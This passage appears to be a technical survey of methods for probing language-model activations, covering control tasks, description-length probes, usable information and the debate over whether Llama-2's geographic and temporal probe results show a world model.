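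A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. If researchers train a network to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable, they should expect to find that information just before the output. The sentiment neuron passes this test because its network predicts the next character of a review, which rarely reveals the writer's feelings. Some other work uses "emergent" to mean that the model appeared suddenly during training, but that is not the meaning here.

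For a *causal* world model, the right half of the diagram must hold too. The model is causally complete if it determines the whole output. Li and colleagues think this may be achievable for networks trained on small mathematical tasks, but unlikely for a system like ChatGPT. The weaker version requires only that the model determine one aspect of the output, picked out by r:

r ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

That aspect must also vary, because any model could "predict" something that never changes.

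Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. At 1 it wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote unfavourable ones, though some of the unfavourable reviews also contained favourable sentences. So the unit influences the tone of the text but doesn't determine the next character. The published evidence for this effect is a few random samples, with no measured rate.

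The intervention is essential because the equation could hold on every ordinary input without the unit having any effect. If a second unit always had the same value as the sentiment unit, and the later layers used only the second, the sentiment unit would predict the tone perfectly until someone changed it without changing the second. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the equation on internal states that no real input would produce.

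In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) deleted the sentiment neuron and trained a new classifier on the remaining units. Accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On a set of short film reviews, classifiers trained on 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the sentiment unit alone. These results refute Radford and colleagues' suggestion that almost all of the network's information about sentiment is in one unit. They don't show that the unit has no effect on what the network writes, because Donnelly and Roegiest measured the accuracy of separate classifiers, not the network's own predictions.

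In another experiment, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each short review, and the accuracy of a classifier using all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The network seems to track the tone of the latest words more than the writer's overall feelings, which are what Li and colleagues put in their diagram. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. If the network's state stands for the writer's feelings, an added "Wonderful" can make it wrong, but if it stands for recent tone, it may be correct.

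Li and colleagues also use the word "local", but in a different sense, to describe a world model that holds only for part of the world. The sentiment network was trained only on product reviews, and Radford and colleagues warn against expecting it to capture the content of text such as image captions. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. If so, a claim about such a system should state which inputs it covers, and failure on other inputs wouldn't refute the claim.

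### Which level a probe reaches

Researchers from different fields often disagree about whether a network represents something because they set different standards. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these standards into three levels.

At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so even your heart rate represents how excited you are. Level 2 requires the information to be useful for the system's goals, to be in a format the system could use, or both. Signals from the retina, for example, contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them a great deal before a simple decoder could identify it. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, and showing that it does usually requires an intervention.

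Baker and colleagues give linear decoding as a standard example of Level 2 analysis, so a successful linear probe doesn't reach Level 3. Even Level 2 assumes that the property matters for the network's task and that the later layers could read it in roughly the way the probe does. A very flexible probe may reach only Level 1, because it might extract information that the later layers couldn't.

Researchers also treat mistakes differently at each level. Suppose a group of brain cells responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, the cells represent "face or outlet", so they are never wrong. At Level 2, researchers can call the response to an outlet a mistake if they assume that the cells' job is to help recognise people. At Level 3, researchers look for the state that led to a particular wrong action, such as greeting the outlet.

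Baker and colleagues say the levels aren't a ranking, since each suits different research. Level 3 leaves out information that a system has stored but can't use yet, such as a phrase memorised by someone just starting to learn a language. But problems arise when researchers have evidence at one level and readers interpret the claim at another. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they thought at and which they published at. Some said they thought at a higher level than they published at, and nobody reported the reverse.

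Showing that a network uses a state doesn't show what the state represents. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, illustrate the problem with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops a finch from singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing seems to disrupt other circuits, so it doesn't isolate what the region does. Hu and colleagues recommend first stating the state's supposed role, then predicting which quantities an intervention should change and which it shouldn't. For example, if a state represents latitude, replacing its value for Oslo with its value for Cairo shouldn't change the network's answers about how to spell "Oslo".

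The table applies these conditions to a property such as latitude. Its last row covers exploited correspondence, which place cells may provide in rats. Each claim needs a stated range of inputs and a threshold chosen before the test.

| Claim | Condition | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple probe can read the property | The activations carry it in a form that the chosen kind of probe can use | Score such probes on held-out items | None of them beats the threshold |
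| The network learned it | No equally simple function can read it from the input | Fit the same kind of probe to the input | The probe on the input does as well |
| It is emergent | No simple function can read it from the output | Fit the same kind of probe to the output | The probe on the output does as well |
| The network uses it | The output depends on this information | Remove it and leave other properties alone | The output is as good as before, although no plausible probe can still read the property |
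| The state stands for a particular value | Changing the value changes the relevant part of the output to match | Set the state to a different value | The output doesn't follow the new value, or unrelated answers change just as much |
| The network got the property wrong on a given input | The wrong value caused the bad output | Push the state towards the true value | The output doesn't improve |
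| The network relies on an internal map | Its success depends on relations between states | Disturb the relations while each state stays tied to its own item | The network does as well as before |

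## Ruling out that the probe does the work

A linear probe that reads latitude from the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 weights, and a non-linear probe can have millions. To find out how much of a score either kind of probe could produce by itself, researchers can test it on labels that the network couldn't represent.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

Suppose that activations have only two numbers and that a researcher trains a probe on two cities, Oslo at (1, 2) and Cairo at (3, 1). Instead of latitudes, the researcher draws labels from a hat and gets 7 for Oslo and −4 for Cairo. The probe needs weights that satisfy

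w₁ + 2w₂ = 7

3w₁ + w₂ = −4

The weights −3 and 5 fit both labels exactly. Some pair of weights would fit any other two labels too, because two equations in two unknowns have a solution unless one city's vector is a multiple of the other's. Likewise, with d cities and d weights, if no row of the activation table A is a weighted sum of the others, then w = A⁻¹y fits any list of labels y.

Two-way categories are easier still, since the probe only has to put each item on the correct side of a boundary. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for n items in general position, a linear classifier with d weights can reproduce

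2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When n is 2d, this comes to exactly half of them. So a classifier with 4,096 weights could perfectly fit half of all the ways to label 8,192 statements true or false.

Held-out scoring exposes such a fit if the held-out items are new. In the example, the probe predicts 4 for a third city at (2, 2), which is unrelated to the next number drawn from the hat. But researchers who probe for parts of speech usually split their data by sentence, so common words such as "the" appear in both the training and held-out sets. A probe can then memorise each word's usual tag. Splitting cities from the same country across the two sets creates a similar problem. Held-out scoring also can't detect a probe that has learned a rule that works on new items, such as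 adding two numbers that the activation contains separately.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by looking words up. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and English sentences with 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word they drew one tag at random, in proportion to how common the tags were, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "The" might become a verb throughout. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang then define

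selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

The non-linear probes in the table are small neural networks with one hidden layer of units between the activation and the prediction. The second linear probe is limited to ten weighted sums of the activation.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, ten weighted sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
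| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with one that had 1,000 hidden units improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the meaningless ones. Fewer hidden units, less training data and a penalty on large weights could all make the non-linear probes more selective. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it mostly did not make them more selective.

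Low selectivity shows that a probe could have relied on lookup, but not that it did. The same probe might detect part of speech in the features when trained on real tags and memorize the tags when trained on random ones.

Control tasks also need to suit the data. In a set of cities where each name appears once, no probe can predict random coordinates for held-out cities, so even a bad probe will look selective. A more useful control would assign each country a random position, shared by all its cities, and test the probe on held-out cities. If the probe did nearly as well on this control as on the real map, it could have learned the real map from country membership alone.

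### Counting the effort

A probe's accuracy doesn't reflect how much training it needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

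Their online code does this indirectly. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K categories. She and Bob both train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks.

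Suppose Alice sends 800 true-or-false labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. If the activations have a clear pattern, she might need 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 bits per label in the successive blocks, or 250 bits in total. If the probe has to memorise many separate cases, she might need 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 bits per label, or 390 in total. Both probes end at 0.2 bits per label, but the second needs far more examples to get there.

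On ELMo's lowest layer, which has a fixed vector for each word, Voita and Titov's probe predicted 93.7% of the real tags correctly and 96.3% of the control tags. But the description length, the amount of data needed to send the tags, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the control tags. One layer up, it was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the control tags. Across ten probe designs on the lowest layer, accuracy was no higher for the real tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

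Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the description length, and got similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how to run both kinds of description-length probe, but cites evidence that online codes usually give tighter estimates. Online codes are also easier to run, since they need only an ordinary probe trained on growing portions of the data.

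### Comparing with an untrained network

An untrained network with the same architecture as the trained one but random weights shows how much of a probe's score comes from the input and the architecture. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, and with 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's own second layer. Selectivity, which is this accuracy minus the probe's accuracy at predicting labels randomly assigned to each word, differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's layer. The trained layer apparently made it harder for the probe to identify words but no harder to identify parts of speech.

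Voita and Titov made a similar comparison on another set of sentences. Encoding the part-of-speech tags took 462 kilobits with word vectors alone, 294 with random layers added and 192 with ELMo's trained first layer. So random layers produced more than half of the saving, probably because they mix in information about neighbouring words.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, shows why this baseline still matters. She trained networks to read the digits of a whole number n and output n/2 if n was even or 3n + 1 if n was odd. A linear probe could read the remainder of n after division by 8 from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the input, equally well whether or not the encoder had been trained. The probe could also read the remainder from the input digits, because in base 8 the remainder is the last digit. The leading digit of the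 answer, which depends on several input digits, was easier to read from the trained encoder.

She then froze each encoder and trained a new output half on top. With 1,000 training numbers, the new half reached 96% accuracy on the trained encoder and 27% on the random one. With 50,000, it reached the same final accuracy on both. Training the encoder had made the information much easier to use, but it wasn't necessary when the new half had enough examples.

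### Whether activations can hold more than the text

All these methods assume that it matters how easily a probe can extract information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if probing is supposed to measure the *amount* of information, it can't tell us anything about the network.

Let S be a sentence, T the part of speech of one of its words, and R the activations that BERT computes from S. Processing can't add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). But two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one can recover the sentence from them. Recovering it is also processing, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), and the two quantities must be equal. A perfect probe would therefore do as well on the text as on BERT's activations, and its score would measure a property of English. The same is true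 for an untrained network that gives different sentences different activations.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between finding a property in the activations and learning the task. They recommend using the most accurate probe, because a lower loss gives a tighter bound on the information. They also reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favors probes that are bad at remembering words, even though remembering words is part of knowing a language.

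Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that real probes fall short of perfect ones. In Basque, knowing BERT's activation left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while knowing a static embedding left only 0.29. Perfect probes could never give that result, because BERT's activation determines the word and the word determines its static embedding. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make information easier to extract, and say that researchers should define "ease of extraction" properly.

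Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide such a definition. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can achieve

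I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f assigns to the correct label y after seeing x, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that any f in V can achieve without seeing x. If V contains every function, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation on x can create usable information.

For example, take two random bits a and b, and let the label be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A linear classifier given only a and b can do no better than guess, so the usable information is 0 bits. Now let one layer of a network add the product ab. The label equals a + b − 2ab, so a linear classifier can get it right every time, and the usable information is 1 bit. The layer added no information that wasn't already in a and b, but it computed a product that the linear classifier couldn't.

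Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *Conditional probing* to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accept the proof but deny that probing should estimate mutual information. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. This reply seems right, and it also explains the R² scores for city locations, since Xu and colleagues show that R² for a linear regression is, up to scaling, usable information for a family of linear predictors.

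Hewitt and colleagues also improve the usual comparison with a baseline. Imagine activations that hold a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't settle it. They'd score below a plain word vector, since most words aren't ambiguous. Conditional probing therefore gives both probes the baseline B and adds the activation h to only one of them:

score(B and h) − score(B alone)

Hewitt and colleagues found 0.20 and 0.16 bits of usable information about parts of speech in ELMo's two upper layers when they subtracted the baseline's score, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits when they used conditional probing. About half of the apparent drop between the layers came from information the word vectors already provided.

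### Linear or non-linear probes

Linear probes are a sensible default for language models because each part of a layer starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, apart from some rescaling. Anything a linear probe can read is therefore in a form the next layer could use directly.

Linear probes can miss a property because the researcher labelled it the wrong way. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on Othello in which linear probes identified discs as black or white only 62–75% of the time, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". A disc's colour depends on whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, combined in the same way as the bits a and b above.

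Linear probes can also fail when a network has more concepts than dimensions. Its activations are then sums of overlapping directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that recovering the concepts requires a non-linear method even though the network combined them linearly.

Differences between prompts can hide a property too. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested whether a probe could identify a digit from earlier in an arithmetic question using the activations at the question's end. On new questions, an ordinary probe identified the digit only 12–27% of the time. The researchers then made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit and subtracted the average activation of the ten, after which a probe identified the digit 79–88% of the time.

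Non-linear probes can read more complicated patterns than linear ones, but they can also compute a property that the network never computed. On plain additions, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* found that an ordinary probe could read both numbers at the end of the prompt with 96–100% accuracy, so a flexible enough probe could add them itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested for this after finding that non-linear probes could read the correct sum even when the model answered wrongly. Probes for the two numbers did well at an early layer, but probes for the sum did well only in deeper layers. The paper argues that if the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the numbers were available.

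That is useful evidence, but later layers may also put the two numbers in a form that makes them easier to add. A more direct check would be to train the same probe on the numbers themselves.

Even a probe restricted to weighted sums can do the computation itself, because addition is a weighted sum. If an activation holds the size of each number along its own direction, a linear probe can output their total even if the network never added them. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases in arithmetic were decodable. For most pairs of concepts, the probes used parts of the activation that overlapped more than chance would predict, partly because related concepts depend on the same digits.

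A more flexible probe can still miss information in the activations. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments in which adding a vector to the activations steered a model's answers in 5 of 72 cases where a two-layer probe and two other methods had all failed to read the answer. It is therefore best to choose the main probe in advance and report real and control scores for several probe sizes.

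### Predicting activations from properties

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turn probing around. Their encoding probe uses ridge regression to predict the activations from a list of known properties. They measure the share of the activations' variance that it fails to explain, 1 − R², on held-out data. Then they remove one set of properties, refit the probe and see how much that share rises:

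contribution of a set = unexplained share without it − unexplained share with all sets

In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These scores aren't comparable because the two tasks differ in labels and difficulty. The encoding probe measures both on one scale, where speech sounds contributed more than the speaker did. In the top layers of a version trained to recognise speakers, ordinary probes still identified speech sounds better than a baseline, but removing speech sounds from the encoding probe made almost no difference.

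Both results can be true of the same activations. If the speaker accounts for 99% of the variance and the speech sound accounts for a cleanly separable 1%, a probe can decode both perfectly.

The method also helps separate correlated properties. In BERT, grammatical properties improved the prediction even when the probe already had static word embeddings, so word identity alone didn't explain the improvement. For addition, researchers could similarly test whether the answer's digits help predict the activations once the probe has both numbers being added.

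The size of a property's contribution doesn't show whether the network uses that property. The network may use even a property with a small contribution, since later layers can respond to a direction with little variance. The result also depends on which properties the researchers include. A property's contribution may be due to something correlated with it that they left out, and Shen and colleagues warn that sets with more numbers in them can explain more.

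### What current studies check

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) are more careful than most in *Character Information in Language Models*. They probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, and tested each probe only on words absent from its training data. They also used separate data to choose which layer to probe, because picking the layer with the best test score inflates the result. Their baseline was the best of several predictors that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

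This baseline changed their conclusions. When the prompt didn't ask for the last letter, probes at the end of the prompt seemed to keep half of their advantage over always guessing the most common answer, but they had no advantage over the word-only predictors. On a letter-counting task, the probes beat those predictors in only 2 of the 16 models, because the way the researchers sampled words made long words likely to have high counts.

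But Acharya and colleagues ran no control task with random labels and no non-linear probes on the words themselves. They say that another 2026 study of letter counting also left out control tasks, because its dataset prevented memorisation. Keeping the training and test words separate doesn't guarantee this, because language models split many words into pieces. If "walking" is in the training set and "jumping" is in the test set, both may end in the token "ing", and a probe can memorise that this token ends in "g".

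## Comparing the probe with what word statistics already contain

People who write about Dallas often mention Austin, and people who write about Milwaukee often mention Chicago. A network that only recorded which words occur together would pick up some geography, and a probe could read it from the network's activations. Control tasks and untrained networks can't reveal this, because the information is real and the network learned it in training. Researchers have to measure separately how much of a probe's score could come from word co-occurrence. The best-studied case is places and dates in Llama-2.

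### The original claim

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only a large collection of correlations or something more like a model of the world. They probed six datasets, including one of places around the world.

| Dataset | Items | What the probe predicted | R², largest Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.86 |
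| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.75 |

Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving its name made little difference, but adding ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. Probes trained without one type of item, such as natural landmarks, mostly still worked on that type, so the model seems to use similar directions for cities and lakes.

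Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found "space neurons" and "time neurons" whose activity followed location or date. One time neuron's activity had a 0.77 correlation with the release dates of songs, films and books, and fixing it at different values changed the decade that the smallest Llama-2 predicted for a work. Setting one space neuron to zero worsened next-word prediction most where the text was about to name a climate category. For another space neuron, the predictions that worsened most were often those where the next word was "Europe".

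They regard these neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features, since nobody trained the neurons on coordinates. But for each neuron they list only the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most, and a neuron that responds to tropical countries could produce the same list as one that responds to latitude.

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "rich spatiotemporal representations of the real world" and have the basic ingredients of a world model. They only conjectured that models use these ingredients in a fuller world model to draw inferences.

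### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion. He argued that what people write about a city correlates with its location, and that finding this correlation inside a model isn't the same as finding a map. On the published map, a fair number of North American cities appear in the Atlantic.

Marcus quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who proposed asking the model how far one of those misplaced cities is from a correctly placed one, to see whether the answer fits the wrong position. Davis bet heavily that it wouldn't, which would be evidence that the model doesn't use the map. He also complained that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the two ends meet.

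The complaints about the Atlantic and longitude apply to the probe more than to the model. Gurnee and Tegmark chose to predict longitude as an ordinary number, so any linear probe would treat it as a line with two ends. Ridge regression also pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of all places, which for an American city often means into the Atlantic. Davis's proposed test is better because it concerns what the model does with a location.

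Marcus also pointed out that researchers had already recovered rough geography from word statistics in 2009 and 2017. Gurnee and Tegmark cite such work, but say that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. In a closer precedent, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard probed static embeddings alongside three early language models, BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The static embeddings often had the lowest error. But the models generally did poorly, with average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so the result left open whether a much larger language model would outperform static embeddings.

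### The same probe on static embeddings

Barenholtz ran the comparison on the datasets of places and people that Gurnee and Tegmark released, with the same training and test split. New probes on Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in the family, reproduced the published scores to within about 0.01. Barenholtz also tested Pythia-2.8B, an open language model trained on less text.

The simplest static baseline takes a vector for each word of a name from a ready-made list, such as GloVe, and averages these vectors. The average can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each entity, such as a particular city. The table covers the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector. Its third column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average from both.

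| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

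Entity vectors do about as well as Pythia on coordinates. For year of death, they reached an R² of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for Pythia and 0.82 for Llama-2. The difference between entity vectors and Llama-2 is small enough to be due to chance.

Entity vectors and Pythia have nearly the same R² on places, but Pythia's median error is half that of entity vectors. R² depends on squared errors, which gives large errors more weight, so Pythia probably locates most cities more accurately than entity vectors do and a minority much less accurately.

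To find out what the probe might be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were most similar to those of place names in each direction. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to the names of American universities such as Purdue. Southern places were closer to words such as "mozambican" and "dengue". In an earlier version of the paper, Barenholtz subtracted each city's similarity to "warm" from its similarity to "cold", and the difference had a correlation of −0.79 with average temperature across 86 cities. Together, these words sort places quite well, although none of them is a coordinate.

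### Why a high R² can mislead

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that their probes might detect only which country each place is in. Barenholtz tested a predictor that guesses the average position of the training places in the same country. He called it an oracle because it is told the country, which is part of the answer. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.91 that probes reach on the largest Llama-2.

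An example with four cities, two in Norway and two in Egypt, shows why. The average latitude of all four is 46 degrees, and the averages for Norway and Egypt are 65 and 27. The last column gives a second predictor, which has the correct two latitudes for each country but swaps them between the cities.

| City | True latitude | Country average | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 60 | 65 | 70 |
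| Tromsø | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| Cairo | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Aswan | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 68 | 272 |
| R² | | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The squared distances from the overall average add up to 1,512. Only 68 of that comes from differences within countries, so a predictor can ignore those differences and still score 1 − 68/1,512, or 0.96. Even the predictor that reverses every north–south relation within a country scores 0.82. Showing that a network has a map of Norway requires a score that depends on Oslo and Tromsø being in the right order.

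Every representation scores poorly within countries. Llama-2's correlation there is 0.36 for latitude, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the model's average prediction for the place's true country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, even though this removed all ordering within countries. The score rose partly because using the true country corrected places that the probe had put in the wrong one.

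Dates are a more extreme case. An oracle given only the century of each person's death has an R² of 1.00 after rounding, because the dataset covers nearly 2,800 years. Within centuries, no representation had a correlation above 0.14.

The usual probe may also understate how much information a network's activations contain about positions within countries. About 96% of the variance lies between countries, so a probe that minimises total error mainly fits those differences. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. R² for the coordinates fell almost to zero, but for Llama-2 the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. These correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict. So Llama-2's activations contain some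 local geography that the usual probe largely misses, and most of it isn't linearly predictable from static vectors.

### Leaving out a continent

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes kept some accuracy when a single country was left out of the training set, but its neighbours stayed in. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and every representation then did worse than always guessing the average position of all places. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors, and −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe.

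Some of this is expected, because if the training set has no American places, nearly all its longitudes lie further east and the probe has to extrapolate a long way. Oceania is more informative, because Asian places share many of its longitudes. Llama-2's median error there was 148 degrees. An error of that size to the west would put Sydney at about 3 degrees east, close to the longitude of London. Perhaps the activations for Australian places resemble those for places in other English-speaking countries, as one would expect if the activations mainly reflect word use.

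Barenholtz ran a similar test on year of death by leaving out whole periods. The language models did slightly better than guessing the average, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while all the static vectors did worse than that.

### What Llama-2 adds

Llama-2 still has a clear advantage on places. Its median error is less than a third of that of the entity vectors, and its lead of about 0.11 in R² remains when Barenholtz allows for chance differences between countries. Most of the improvement over GloVe must come from the processing in Llama-2's later layers. Cutting its activations to 300 dimensions, as many as GloVe has, lowered R² for latitude only from 0.88 to 0.86, so the lead doesn't come from having more dimensions. Averaging the model's starting vectors over all of a name's tokens gave an R² of only 0.53, so the lead doesn't come simply from combining those tokens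 either.

The entity vectors also have unfair advantages over Llama-2. Barenholtz supplies them with the identity of each place, which Llama-2 has to work out from the name, and they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets. They exist for only 89% of the places and 63% of the people, and the covered items are easier for every representation. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed word associations can produce most of the score once someone has identified the entity, and not as a fair comparison with the language model.

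The largest model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, but Gurnee and Tegmark's strongest results come from a model ten times its size. Larger models might order places better within countries or do better when a continent is held out. Barenholtz's conclusion, which is well supported, is that decoding accuracy and success on new items can't establish that language models have world models. He doesn't conclude that they lack them. Showing that a model has a map would require evidence like the local geography in Llama-2's activations, which so far is modest.

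### How word counts produce maps and circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why static embeddings contain such structure. They start from a table M that compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

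P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P(i) is how common word i is. The entry M(i, j) in the table M is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn a vector w for each word so that, approximately, wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ M(i, j). The solution uses the eigenvectors of M, which are lists of numbers that M only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues dominate the embedding.

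Take the four seasons, and suppose that M depends only on how far apart two seasons are: 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the eigenvectors are:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.1 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.9 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.1 |

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.1 gives every season the same number, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.9 give spring the coordinates (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0) and winter (0, −1). These points lie around a circle in calendar order, although the only input was how often words occur together.

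Karkada and colleagues prove that whenever co-occurrence depends only on distance and the items are evenly spaced around a loop, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines. The slowest waves usually dominate, so months form a circle. Years, which have a first and a last, form an open curve. For places, the main components vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can combine them to approximate latitude. In two dimensions, using four times as many components roughly halves the squared error.

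The researchers found the predicted shapes for months and years in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The evidence for geography is weaker. For the 48 contiguous US states, they chose the theory's two constants by eye, and its predictions match the data only qualitatively. They also left out Gemma's largest component, because it mainly separated states whose names have two tokens, such as New York, from the rest.

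The circle of months still appeared after researchers removed all direct information about how often months occur near each other. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, and each month's links to such words were enough to recover the order. The same probably applies to places, so a researcher couldn't rule out word statistics as an explanation just by removing sentences that mention two cities together.

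Related work extends the idea to other shapes. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct their input, on synthetic data whose features were correlated like points on a circle, a figure of eight or a sphere. Non-linear networks arranged the features much as linear ones did when they had only two or three hidden dimensions, but differently when they had more. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) treats categories similarly, starting from the finding that words co-occur less the further apart they are in a tree of concepts.

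The theory also suggests another explanation for the probe's failure on held-out continents. If a model stores location as a combination of waves, its map is a curved sheet. A linear probe trained on four continents finds a mixture of waves that matches latitude there but needn't match it on the fifth. The failure is therefore good evidence against a single direction that means "north" everywhere, but weaker evidence that the model has no map.

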